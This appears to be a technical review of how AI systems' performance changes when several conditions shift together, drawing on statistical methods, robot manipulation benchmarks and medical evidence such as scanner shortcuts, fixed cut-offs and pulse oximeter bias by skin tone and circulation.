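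When the condition fails, the framework calculates the range of results that fit both the experiments and a stated set of restrictions. In a medical version of the researchers' two-site example, a hospital with a new scanner and a new workflow has sensitivity 12 points lower than a hospital with neither. The data determine the total loss from the scanner and workflow, but not how much each contributes. If neither loss can exceed 10 points, each must be between 2 and 10.

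For the loan experiments, Boyarsky and colleagues added three restrictions in turn. They capped the size of each effect, then assumed that a higher interest rate does not make credit more beneficial, then assumed that no interaction or squared term is larger than any direct effect. For Bosnia, the third restriction cut the width of the range from about 4,390 revenue units to 90, leaving a range of 37 to 127. The experiment there had found an effect of 80. Morocco differed from the other countries in ways that their experiments gave no information about, and its range after all three restrictions was −1,653 to 4,763. The actual effect was 81.

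The narrow range for Bosnia came largely from a strong assumption about interactions. When the researchers used a milder version of the third restriction, which compared each interaction only with the direct effects of its own two factors, they could not tell whether the effect was positive. The same happened when they removed any one of the six countries. The answer also depended on how they split the data for fitting, and in four of seven splits no set of effects satisfied both the data and the restrictions. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between −1,070 and 1,407.

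The framework also assumes that differences between sites shift the outcome equally for everyone at a site. Using it would therefore mean assuming that no scanner harms performance only for older patients. As it stands, it suits predictions of a new hospital's overall performance better than predictions for a particular patient group there. The researchers' advice on reporting is more useful for medical testing. They recommend choosing the restrictions before the analysis and showing the range after adding each one, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

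### Interactions from one-factor-at-a-time data

Under some conditions, tests that change only one factor at a time can also reveal interactions. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) does this by using the spread of the results as well as their average. Suppose a measurement averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a drug raises the average to 20. The standard deviation stays at 2 if the drug adds 10 to every result, but rises to 4 if it doubles every result. If two drugs each raised the average to 20 and the standard deviation to 4 when tested alone, an analyst could predict an average of 40 for the two together, instead of the 30 expected if each drug added 10.

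This reasoning depends on where the random variation enters. If the drug added 10 on average but also made patients' responses more variable, the standard deviation could rise to 4 without any doubling. The researchers' model, called DExtrI, therefore places the variation inside the curve that creates the interaction:

Y = Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ g_k(β_k · x + h_k(ε))

Here Y is the outcome, the f terms are the separate effects of the factors x, and ε is random variation. Each g is a nonlinear curve that depends on several factors at once. The researchers proved that data from changing one factor at a time determine the whole model, including the interactions, if several conditions hold. The interaction part must always rise with ε, ε must have no upper or lower limit, and the curves must be smooth and belong to a certain mathematical family. Different interactions must also involve different sets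 of factors and respond differently to ε.

They tried the method on two collections of laboratory tests of cancer drugs, training it on single drugs and predicting the effects of combinations. On the O'Neil collection, they trained it on 11,856 measurements and predicted 358,560. Its mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a neural network that only added the drugs' effects. On the much larger ALMANAC collection, the additive network had the lower error, 0.73 compared with 0.82 for the method. The errors are large on both collections. An error of 1.05 means a typical prediction was off by about one standard deviation of the single-drug measurements.

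The researchers could not have determined from single-drug data which method to trust on which collection. They also do not establish how well their own method works when its assumptions hold only approximately, and the neural networks they used do not enforce all of those assumptions.

The idea could help with the faint tumours described earlier, because the spread of a program's scores shows how many of them lie just above the cut-off. But the proof requires factors that vary continuously, such as X-ray dose, so it does not cover a change from one make of scanner to another.

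### Interactions that a model invents

A generative model trained on the tested combinations can always produce data for an untested one, even when the tested combinations do not determine it. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) examines how far to trust such data from *flow-matching* models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data for a stated set of conditions.

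Their main test used a simulator of the light signals that wearable devices use to measure the pulse. The signal depends on the amounts of melanin and blood in the skin, and the researchers could set how strongly the two interact. In each experiment, they withheld one corner of the grid of conditions, trained a model on the rest, and compared the interaction it generated in that corner with the true one.

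The model recovered almost the whole interaction when melanin and blood volume were both high, but only 31% when both were low, although the two combinations were equally far from the training data. A simple pattern in the training data still held when both were high but failed when both were low, near a physical boundary. The training data could not have shown where the pattern would fail.

The researchers then set the true interaction to zero, so that the effects of melanin and blood volume were additive. The models still generated interactions, which were 19% as large as the full-strength interaction in the low corner and 8% as large in the high corner. An interaction in generated data is therefore weak evidence of a real one.

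Ordinary measures of quality would not have revealed these errors, because the interaction made up only about 0.3% of the signal's variation. When the researchers withheld three quarters of the grid, the model's overall error in the low region was still only about 17% of the size of the response, but its predicted interaction was no more accurate than predicting no interaction. Recovery of the interaction also depended on the scale used. In the high corner, it fell from about 100% to 50% when the researchers converted the signals to a standard measure of pulse strength.

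The models did better where the training data constrained the answer more. For pairs of drugs given to yeast, the researchers withheld a block of doses surrounded by tested ones, and the model recovered 98% of the interaction. For pairs of genes activated together in cells, the model recovered 66% when the training data included each gene in other pairs and 41% when it did not. Even in the better of the two gene cases, the spurious part of the prediction was 80% as large as the true interaction.

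Patient group, scanner make and hospital are more like the genes than the doses, since no scanner make lies between two others. A developer who wants to predict how an AI will perform for older patients on a new scanner should therefore have results for older patients on other scanners and for other patient groups on the new one. Any interaction predicted from those results would still need checking on real cases.

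### What a test plan needs

Every level must appear in at least one tested combination, because none of these methods applies to a scanner make that nobody has tested. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models to recognise properties such as shape, size and colour, and none coped properly with values absent from training. On new combinations of familiar values, accuracy was mostly higher when the closest training combination shared more of those values. If an untested combination matters, developers should therefore test combinations that differ from it in only one factor.

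The tested combinations must also be linked. In the 960-combination example, results from 32 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine the rest if effects add. But an additive formula would fit any results from those 32 perfectly, so they can't be used to test the formula. The 160-combination covering array leaves 128 results for that.

A developer who allows interactions between two factors, and rules out only those among all three, has 295 numbers to estimate. The 160 combinations are no longer enough to determine them all, and every pair of levels whose interaction matters has to appear in some test. For example, the two studies of Saige-Dx did not test it on a Siemens machine with an earlier exam. Their results can determine its performance on that pair if the effects of the two conditions add and both studies included the same other make of machine, but not if the conditions may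 interact.

Test sites should include hospitals that use more than one scanner model, and developers should report results for each scanner within each hospital. FDA's draft guidance allows separate tables for each factor, but these do not show which combinations are linked.

The plan should also state and justify the largest interaction the developer assumes. The spare results can help set that limit. If the largest interaction among 20 similar pairs of patient group and scanner were 4 points, a limit of 5 points would be reasonable for the next pair, though its interaction could still exceed that. In the worked example, a 5-point limit would mean that sensitivity could be as low as 73%, so a hospital that required 75% would still have to test the combination.

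## What controlled experiments show when several conditions change at once

Whether a 5-point limit on an interaction is realistic depends on how large interactions usually are. To measure an interaction, researchers test a system under reference conditions, under each change alone and under both changes together, keeping everything else the same. Much of the evidence comes from robotics, where researchers can control these conditions. They can cover a table with patterned paper, add clutter, or do both, and have the robot attempt the same task each time. In a simulator, they can repeat this thousands of times. Medicine has few experiments of this kind because researchers can't change a characteristic such as a patient's age and then repeat the scan.

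Robots are an imperfect comparison for diagnostic software. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's early mistake changes what it sees next, so errors can build up during a task. A program that reads a single scan has no such feedback, so interactions between conditions could be larger in robots.

### Pairs no harder than one change alone

An early study, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), found that combining changes did little extra harm. It tested a robot arm that had learned from about 115,000 human demonstrations of various tasks. The arm had to pick up named objects, such as a drink can, from a countertop. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in its usual surroundings, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 80.6% with new objects nearby and 52.8% with new table textures. The study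 then combined the new table textures with each of the other two changes.

| Changes | Prediction from adding effects | Prediction from multiplying success rates | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New table texture and background | 50.0% | 51.2% | 55.6% |
| New table texture and nearby objects | 41.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |

In both cases the robot did slightly better than either rule predicts, and about as well as with the new table texture alone. But there were few trials, only about 36 for each pair judging by the percentages, so the 50.0% is uncertain by about 16 points either way. The additive prediction is uncertain by more than 20 points either way, because it combines the sampling errors of three small tests. These results can't rule out a large interaction in either direction.

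The researchers also ran a bigger experiment in simulation, where a smaller control program learned to move blocks and open a door. They tested all 21 pairs of seven factors, including lighting, textures and the positions of the table and camera. For each pair they calculated

(success with both changes − success with the harder change alone) / success with the harder change alone

The result was between −6% and 6% for 16 of the 21 pairs. In two of the other five, the robot did better with both changes than with the harder change alone. Xie and colleagues concluded that the effects of most pairs do not compound, so developers can study the factors separately.

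A result within 6% of the harder change is difficult to interpret when the milder change does little damage by itself, because it fits both "no worse than the harder change" and "success rates multiply". If success rates multiply, the success rate with both changes equals the harder change's success rate times the share of successes that survive the milder change. The combined rate is then lower than the harder change's rate by the milder change's own percentage loss. A pair whose milder change reduces successes by 5% would score −5% and fall within the 6% band, even though the second change did all the damage that multiplying predicts. On the real robot, new backgrounds reduced successes by only 3%. In simulation, the largest loss from any single change was about 40 points with 5 training environments and less than 10 points with 100.

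### A shortfall in every pair

A later and much larger experiment seems to contradict this. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used LIBERO, a common set of simulated tabletop tasks, to test OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The model succeeds on 97.1% of the unchanged tasks. They altered the layout of objects, the background, the lighting, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position and the amount of image noise, and ran 2,000 trials for each change alone and for each of the 15 pairs. They left out changes to the instructions because the model largely ignored the instructions.

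Their measure of interaction looks unfamiliar, but it reduces to one of the earlier prediction rules. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change, s₁₁ for the rate with both, and S for the sum of the four. If each condition has the same number of trials, a share s₁₁/S of all the successful trials had both changes. The share that had the first change is (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S, and the share that had the second is (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S. The researchers define the gap as

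gap = s₁₁/S − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S²

Putting both terms over S² gives a numerator of

s₁₁(s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁) − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁)

Most of the terms cancel when the brackets are multiplied out, which leaves

gap = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / S²

The gap is therefore negative exactly when

s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀)

The share of normal performance that remains after both changes is smaller than the product of the shares that remain after each change alone. Equivalently, performance under both changes is lower than multiplying the success rates would predict.

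The gap was negative for all 15 pairs. Its size is hard to interpret, since a gap of only −0.016 for background and camera corresponds to a shortfall of 13 percentage points. The success rates are easier to read. Here are five of the pairs:

| Changes | Success with each alone | Adding effects | Multiplying success rates | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 85.8%, 82.1% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 67.1% |
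| Background and image noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Background and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 46.0% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Layout and lighting | 71.8%, 82.1% | 56.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Camera and starting position | 57.3%, 39.1% | −0.7% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

A count over all 15 pairs shows that how often a combination does worse than predicted depends almost entirely on the rule used to make the prediction.

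| Prediction rule | Pairs that did worse than predicted | Actual minus predicted success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Take the worse single condition | 15 | −27 to −9 |
| Multiply success rates | 15 | −13 to −3 |
| Add the effects | 7 | −9 to +20 |
| Add log-odds | 0 | +17 to +31 |

The fifth rule, multiplying failure rates, predicts a failure rate above 100% for 14 of the 15 pairs. These calculations use the main experiment's 97.1% success rate as the reference. The choice of reference hardly matters for multiplying success rates, because all 15 pairs would still fall short of the predicted success rate if the reference were 100%.

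Fei and colleagues' data support the claim that the effects of different changes on a model's robustness are not independent, but not their stronger conclusion that robustness cannot be broken down into separate effects. Predictions made by adding the separate losses were wrong by about 6 points on average, and subtracting a further 10 points from each as a safety margin would have avoided overestimating success for any of the 15 pairs of changes. The largest errors underestimated success, and came from pairs that included a new starting position. That change alone cut success to 39%, and adding the losses counts the second one in full, even for tasks the robot was already failing.

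The milder changes are closer to those in medicine, where most single effects are small. Success stayed above 70% when only the layout, background, lighting or noise changed. For five of the six possible pairs of these changes, success was 2 to 9 percentage points below the additive prediction. As with the faint tumour described earlier, the robot must have failed some tasks under both changes together that it could complete under either one alone.

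Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The researchers' own test found 12 of the 15 statistically significant, and the other three all involved lighting. The bigger limitation is that all 15 results come from one model in one simulator.

### Collapses to one task in eight

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports the most dramatic results. It tested five robot models on eight tasks, with 20 combinations of two or three disturbances. In three of the combinations, every model's success rate fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although the models had succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of attempts with each disturbance alone. All three included an altered container, meaning a change to the shape of the object or its container and to how the two fit together. The table shows two of these combinations.

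| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered container alone | 69.6% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| New object colour alone | 94.2% | 92.5% | 86.7% | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| Both | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 12.9% |
| Gripper out of step with arm, alone | 69.6% | 83.8% | 79.6% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Altered container and gripper out of step | 12.5% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

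Multiplying the success rates for each change alone predicts a success rate between 68% and 89% for the altered container with a new colour. If the results are right, every model's actual success rate is lower than predicted by at least 55 percentage points, which is the size of the interaction between the two changes.

But the scores are suspiciously alike. Five models with different designs all scored close to 12.5%, or one in eight, on a set of eight tasks. The percentages fit 30 attempts at each task, so a model that always completed one task and never completed the other seven would score exactly 12.5%. The second disturbance also made almost no difference. A new colour and a mistimed gripper led to the same result, although they are very different problems.

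Most of the tasks may have become impossible in the combined test, but only if it used a harsher version of the altered container than the single test did, because a new colour cannot stop an object from fitting into a container. The benchmark's detailed results do not settle this, because they give only an average for each combination, not results by task. Two of the scores are 12.9%, or 31 successes in 240 attempts. That is more than could have come from one task, so at least one success came from a second task, but the remaining tasks could have been impossible or nearly so.

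Other results also suggest that the combined tests were not just the single tests put together. When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put its load, the five models succeeded in 15% to 21% of attempts. When the researchers also jolted the arm out of position, success was 60% to 81%, even though a jolt should not clear the blocked space. π0.5 completed 65% of tasks after losing hold of the object and 94% when someone reworded the instruction partway through, which did no harm on its own, but only 17.5% when both happened. That drop could be a real interaction, but it could equally come from a change in how the experimenters made the robot lose the object.

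*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes six rounds of human checks to make sure tasks with one disturbance were still possible, but no such check for combinations. It also compares each combination only with the lowest score under a single disturbance, and acknowledges that a lower score does not by itself prove an interaction. Until someone shows that a person or a scripted controller can complete the combined tasks, the three collapses are poor evidence of how often such failures occur.

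Less striking combinations in the same study may be more informative. Three consisted of changes that were mild for nearly every model:

- a different object size and table texture
- degraded images and a reworded instruction
- a new object colour, table texture and lighting.

This gives 15 results across five models, all 1 to 12 percentage points below the prediction from multiplying success rates. The range is similar to the one Fei and colleagues found, but it comes from several models instead of one. Each figure is based on about 240 attempts, so many of the shortfalls could individually be due to chance, but chance would rarely put all 15 below the prediction. A difference between the single-condition and combined tests could produce this pattern, so these results deserve some of the same doubt.

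### Combinations chosen because they do damage

Xiao and colleagues tested 12 robot models under three combinations of changed conditions and measured the share of normal performance that each model kept. The average was 16.5% with two changes, 8.5% with four and 2.9% with eight. The two changes were errors added to the robot's movements and a new starting position. The eight changes included a larger object, a shifted and partly hidden camera image, and new lighting.

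The researchers deliberately searched for the combinations behind these figures. They began with 268 settings of individual changes and identified those that did the most damage or best separated the performance of two leading models. They then combined these settings and kept the combinations that harmed both models' performance the most without reducing both to zero. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives little information about how models perform under a typical combination.

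Low scores can also occur without an interaction. Eight independent changes that each left 64% of normal performance would together leave 2.8%, since 0.64⁸ = 0.028. Some single changes were much more damaging. At its harshest setting, a new starting position left the two leading models with 14% of normal performance on average, and errors in movement left them with 30%. If these two effects were independent, together they would leave about 4%. Separate effects of this size could therefore account for scores as low as those in the study, although the 4% figure does not predict the score for the two-change combination, which used settings drawn from a wider set and a different group of tasks.

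The remaining success rate is also so close to zero that an interaction of any kind would be almost impossible to detect. The 12 models completed only 22.3% of the unchanged tasks on average, so keeping 2.9% of that means succeeding less than once in 100 attempts.

The ranking of the models changed from one combination of conditions to another. X-VLA kept 52.4% of its performance with two changes, more than any other model, but only 3.5% with four and 0.9% with eight. GR00T1.5 kept 14.1% with two changes, 17.6% with four and 7.7% with eight. The larger combinations did not include all the changes in the smaller ones, so the number of changes was not the only difference between them. Still, a buyer who chose X-VLA for its result with two changes would have had one of the weakest models with four or eight.

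### Familiar conditions in an unfamiliar combination

In the experiments so far, most of the changes exposed the robot to conditions outside its training data. An AI program in a hospital may have the easier problem of handling new combinations of conditions that each appeared in its training data.

In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) controlled which combinations of conditions a robot saw in training. The conditions included object type, table height and camera position. With five conditions of four values each, demonstrating every combination would take 1,024 set-ups. Starting from one reference set-up and changing one condition at a time would take 16. Another plan is to change the conditions in turn and keep each change, which shows the robot a wider mix of combinations for about the same effort. In simulation,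 robots trained with plans like these generally did better than robots trained on the same number of demonstrations of randomly chosen combinations.

On a real robot, Gao and colleagues tested 90 settings designed to show whether it could combine what it had learned.

| Training data | Success in the 90 settings | Success in entirely new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations plus an older collection of robot data | 59 (66%) | 77.5% |
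| Varied demonstrations only | 28 (31%) | 27.5% |
| Demonstrations without variation, plus the older collection | 22 (24%) | 2.5% |

The robot needed both ingredients. The older collection, BridgeData V2, consisted of robot demonstrations recorded elsewhere, so the robot could not have learned from it how to handle the new room's combinations. It presumably learned from that collection which visual differences it could ignore. EAGLE, the lung tumour program, was likewise built from a large general model.

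The 59 successes show that a robot can often handle a combination it never saw in training, but they do not measure an interaction. The 31 failures could have come from the combinations or from single conditions the robot had not learned well. To tell these apart, one would have to subtract the losses each condition causes alone from the combined loss, as in the experiments on unfamiliar changes.

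Xiao and colleagues also trained π0.5 further on demonstrations with the combination of four changes, and its score for that combination rose by 31.8 points on tasks held back from training. Training on a larger number of Fei and colleagues' demonstrations, which contain one kind of change at a time, raised it by only 10.9 points. But the first set contained variants of the combination used in the test, so the result shows that training on a combination helps with that combination but leaves open whether it helps with others.

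### Crossed experiments in medicine

Some medical experiments have a similar design, but none of those described here compares how often a diagnostic program fails under combined changes with the effects of each change alone. PLISM, a public collection of microscope images, comes closest. It contains images of 46 types of human tissue, stained under 13 conditions and recorded on 13 devices, from slide scanners to smartphones. Researchers have used it to test the robustness of pathology models by measuring how much a model's numerical description of the same tissue changes with a new stain, a new scanner or both. This separates the effects of stain and scanner cleanly, which hospital records rarely allow. However, a large change in the description may not alter the diagnosis, and a small change can alter it in a borderline case.

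Two other projects, Med-MAT and CrossMed, group medical images by type of image, body part and task, and hold out some combinations from training. A model might train on chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, then be tested on X-rays of another body part. In both projects, models did better on a held-out combination when their training data shared some of its elements. This agrees with the robot results on training, but a new body part is a much bigger change than a new make of scanner. Neither project sets out to compare its results with predictions based on the separate effect of each change.

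### Why the studies disagree

The choice of scale explains only part of the disagreement between the robot studies, because their results still differ on the same scale. On Xie and colleagues' measure, all 15 of Fei and colleagues' pairs fall outside the 6% band, at 18% to 51% below the result for the harder change alone.

Severity explains more of the difference between the two experiments. In the second, even the mildest change reduced the robot's successes by 12%. If success rates multiply, the success rate for every pair of changes must then be at least 12% lower than for the harder change alone, even without any interaction. In the first, many of the milder changes may have reduced successes by less than 6%, so adding one to a harder change would have done little further harm.

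The mix of tasks also affects the results. Suppose half of a robot's tasks are easy and half are delicate, and that either a new camera position or new lighting makes it fail all the delicate tasks and none of the easy ones. Each change alone cuts success from 100% to 50%. Multiplying predicts 25% for the two together, but the robot would still complete the easy half, so its success rate would stay at 50%. Averages over tasks like these make combinations look harmless, as most of them did in the first experiment. The shortfalls in the second experiment are more noteworthy because any tasks that fail under each of several changes would have pushed the results up. Combinations could look harmless in medicine for the same reason if a few faint tumours accounted for most of the misses on every scanner.

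Much of the difference in tone between the studies comes from how researchers chose which combinations to test. Two of the studies tested every pair of their selected factors, so their results show how often those factors interacted. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 20 combinations out of thousands and highlighted three, and Xiao and colleagues chose theirs for how much they harmed performance. The main change between 2023 and 2026 was in what researchers looked for, so comparing only the headline results could wrongly suggest that robots became much less robust.

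Training diversity is another plausible cause, but the evidence is indirect. In the first experiment, more varied training shrank the effects of single changes, and smaller effects probably limit how large interactions can be. Xie and colleagues found that adding demonstrations of unrelated tasks, such as opening a fridge, made the real robot more robust to new surroundings in general. But none of these studies measured the size of interactions on the same tests before and after widening the training data. For some models, broader training could instead make interactions larger, if it removed the simple failures and left only those that need two conditions at once.

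### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would test every combination, or a random sample drawn before any results were seen. It would use the same tasks or patients in every condition, include mild and severe versions of each change, and compare models with narrow and broad training. The researchers would publish each rule's predictions before running the combined tests. For robots, they would also have a person or a scripted controller complete every combined task to show that it was possible, and report the results for each task.

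An experiment must be large to detect an interaction. With success rates like those in the worked example (92%, 86%, 84% and about 78%), an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction requires roughly 1,600 cases in each of the four conditions, and a 10-point interaction requires about 400 in each. Fei and colleagues ran enough trials to detect the smaller effect, but Xie and colleagues ran far too few real-robot trials to detect either. Using the same cases in every condition would reduce the number needed.

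A pathology department could run a medical version with stored tumour samples of known diagnosis from younger and older patients. It could stain neighbouring slices of each sample in two laboratories and scan every slide on two machines, producing eight combinations of patient group, laboratory and scanner. Each tumour would appear in all four pairings of laboratory and scanner, so only the comparison between age groups would involve different patients. The Mount Sinai team has already done the scanner part by rescanning its lung tumour slides on three machines.

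Such an experiment would leave out much of what makes hospitals different, including how they select patients and define disease. But it would show directly whether a program misses more cancers in older patients on a new scanner than expected from the separate drops in sensitivity for age and scanner. It could also test the other prediction methods on the same slides. Researchers could withhold the diagnoses from one combination, estimate the program's sensitivity there from its confidence scores or from edited images, and compare each estimate with the true figure.

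## Evidence in medicine that conditions interact

Research on medical images and sensors points to at least three ways in which two conditions can do more harm together than their separate effects predict. It is much less clear how often this happens in hospitals, because few clinical studies are relevant and most of those had too few patients to detect a moderate interaction.

### A shortcut tied to the scanner

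A network can use the scanner as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) created such a shortcut on purpose with breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients at a US university hospital. The researchers trained networks to tell image slices that contain a tumour from slices that do not. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. In other training sets, the tumour slices all came from one ethnic group, or all from women with the same menopausal status.

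The table gives the accuracy of one type of network. The validation images had the same link as the training images, while the test images came from 150 randomly chosen patients.

| What went with the tumour label in training | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52% |

The last network labelled all the 1.5-tesla images as tumours and all the 3-tesla images as healthy. Ten repeats with different patients gave the same result. The errors were all in healthy images at 1.5 tesla and tumour images at 3 tesla, the two pairings that the validation set lacked. Tables of validation accuracy by scanner and by diagnosis would not have exposed the problem, because the network was almost perfect on both scanners and both diagnoses in that set.

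Real hospital data rarely link scanner and diagnosis as perfectly as the MRI experiment did, but a partial link was enough to mislead the pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues. The MRI experiment also left out pairings of scanner and diagnosis, rather than scanner and patient group. A shortcut could still create an interaction with patient group. For example, a program biased towards "healthy" on 3-tesla images might still find an obvious tumour in fatty tissue but miss a faint one in dense tissue.

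A model can learn a shortcut only from a clue it can detect in the data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this with labelling errors. For each of 11 pairings of a medical image dataset and a patient trait, they relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy before training. The errors did no statistically significant harm when a network's AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, as with sex in photographs of the retina (0.64). When the group was easier to recognise, as with sex in chest X-rays (0.98 or more), accuracy fell more, mainly for the mislabelled group.

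A hospital's poor labelling of one group can therefore harm that group in one type of image but not another. Scanners and hospitals are often easy to recognise, which may be why field strength misled the MRI networks much more than ethnicity did. That comparison is not exact, because the ethnicity network was trained on half as many patients.

### Two small shifts and a fixed cut-off

The faint tumour described earlier is an example of a general problem with fixed cut-offs. Suppose the scores of sick patients are normally distributed, with a mean 2 standard deviations above the cut-off. Suppose also that one patient group and a new scanner each lower these scores by half a standard deviation.

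| Condition | Centre of the curve above the cut-off | Missed per 1,000 sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0 | 23 |
| Patient group only | 1.5 | 67 |
| New scanner only | 1.5 | 67 |
| Both | 1.0 | 159 |

Each condition alone adds 44 misses to the baseline of 23. If the two effects added, the program would miss 111 cases under both conditions, but it misses 159. The score shifts add exactly, and the interaction arises only because scores are more concentrated in the part of the curve that the second shift moves below the cut-off. If healthy patients' scores fell by the same amount, the AUC would not change, so these misses would not show up in it.

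Shifts of this kind occur in real programs. The model in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.85 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, but at the same cut-off it found 43% of enlarged hearts in White patients and 60% in Black patients. It also found 59% on images taken from back to front and 46% on images taken from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart.

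The study does not give results for race and direction together. The cut-off probably causes little interaction in this model, because the normal curve is nearly flat near its centre, so when sensitivity is close to 50%, a second shift lowers it by about as much as the first. The risk of an interaction is greater for programs with high sensitivity, which are the ones hospitals are most likely to buy.

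### Two losses of signal

Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, provide some of the clearest evidence of an interaction in medicine. Dark skin absorbs more of the light, and poor circulation weakens the pulse in the signal. The signal may be strong enough for an accurate reading with either condition alone, but not with both. An AI program that uses these readings would also be affected by their errors.

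In *Low perfusion and missed diagnosis of hypoxemia by pulse oximetry*, Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues tested two oximeters on volunteers. They counted a low oxygen level as missed when the device read 92% to 96% while a blood sample showed less than 88%. With poor circulation, the devices missed 1.1% of low levels in people with light skin, 8.2% in people with medium skin and 21.1% in people with dark skin. With better circulation, miss rates were similar for all skin tones, according to JournalFeed's *Pulse Oximetry's Color Bias*. If skin tone makes no difference when circulation is better, adding the separate effects of skin tone and poor circulation gives an expected miss rate of about 1% for dark skin with poor circulation. The observed rate was about 20 percentage points higher, and that difference is the interaction.

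How often oximeters missed low oxygen levels also depended on the device. For people with dark skin and poor circulation, the Masimo oximeter missed 30.2% of low levels and the Nellcor oximeter missed 7.9%. A hospital that knew the average effect of skin tone and circulation across devices would still not have known how its own oximeters performed.

In *Racial effects on masimo pulse oximetry*, Masimo's researchers Sharma, Barker and colleagues (2024) dispute the finding, objecting that the earlier study used discontinued devices and placed the sensors inconsistently. They reanalysed 7,183 readings from 75 healthy volunteers who wore a current Masimo sensor. Poor circulation raised the average reading by 0.45 percentage points in Black volunteers and 1.03 points in White volunteers, a small interaction in the opposite direction to the earlier study's. The sensor did not miss any low oxygen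 levels when circulation was poor.

These results are reassuring about the current sensor, but only 12 Black volunteers had readings with both poor circulation and an oxygen level below 90%. If one person's readings tend to be right or wrong together, finding no misses in 12 people is compatible with misses in about one person in five. The researchers also warmed the volunteers rather than cooling them, so circulation may have been better than in very sick patients. Both studies could be right if newer sensors have reduced the interaction.

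Studies of patients have confirmed some of the separate effects. Healio (2025) reports that dark skin and the strength of the pulse signal were each associated with falsely high readings in critically ill patients. AARC's *More Evidence Suggests Pulse Oximetry Fails People of Color* (2026) describes a British study of 903 people in 24 intensive care units, in which oximeters missed low oxygen more often in darker-skinned patients. Neither finding shows whether dark skin and poor circulation compound in patients as they did in the volunteers.

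The same mechanism could affect programs that read images. Imaging a dense breast at a low X-ray dose would also combine two losses of signal. The M-SYNTH team could have tested this pairing but did not report results for it.

### Patient group and hospital

Some of the best evidence on AI comes from chest X-rays. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on images from Boston to recognise three diseases or the absence of any finding. They measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between patient groups defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race together, first on Boston images and then on images from other hospitals.

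A change in this gap is an interaction between patient group and hospital on the additive scale:

gap at the new hospital − gap at home = change for one group − change for the other

A model trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy patients did about equally well for men and women there. When Yang and colleagues tested it in Boston, the share of sick patients it wrongly called healthy rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women. If the effects of sex and hospital had simply added together, the rise for women would also have been about 0.8 points, so the interaction was about 3 points. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, but uneven changes between groups contributed significantly to the gaps in all the tasks and traits they examined.

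The models that were fairest at home in Boston were not always the fairest elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap at home and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 pairings of task and trait, and positive but below 0.5 in another three. Overall AUC carried over well in every case. A developer could therefore use home results to choose an accurate model for a new hospital, but often not to choose a fair one.

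If patient group and hospital never interacted, each model's gap would be the same at both hospitals and all the correlations would be 1. Sampling error can lower a correlation but would not by itself produce a clearly negative one. The interaction must therefore have differed between models, so measuring it in one model may be of little use in predicting it in another.

The study does not identify the cause. The hospitals differed in patients, equipment and labelling, and the researchers chose a new cut-off for each collection of images. A hospital that kept the original cut-off could see a larger or smaller interaction. Shortcuts probably played a part, because models whose internal features revealed less about patients' demographics had smaller gaps at the new hospitals. Choosing models by this measure led to smaller gaps there than choosing the models with the smallest gaps at the original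 hospitals.

### Patient group and imaging method

A difference between patient groups can come from the way hospitals image them. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, found that the technical settings of an X-ray affect how AI recognises a patient's race. Correcting for these settings reduced bias in underdiagnosis (falsely claiming that a patient is healthy).

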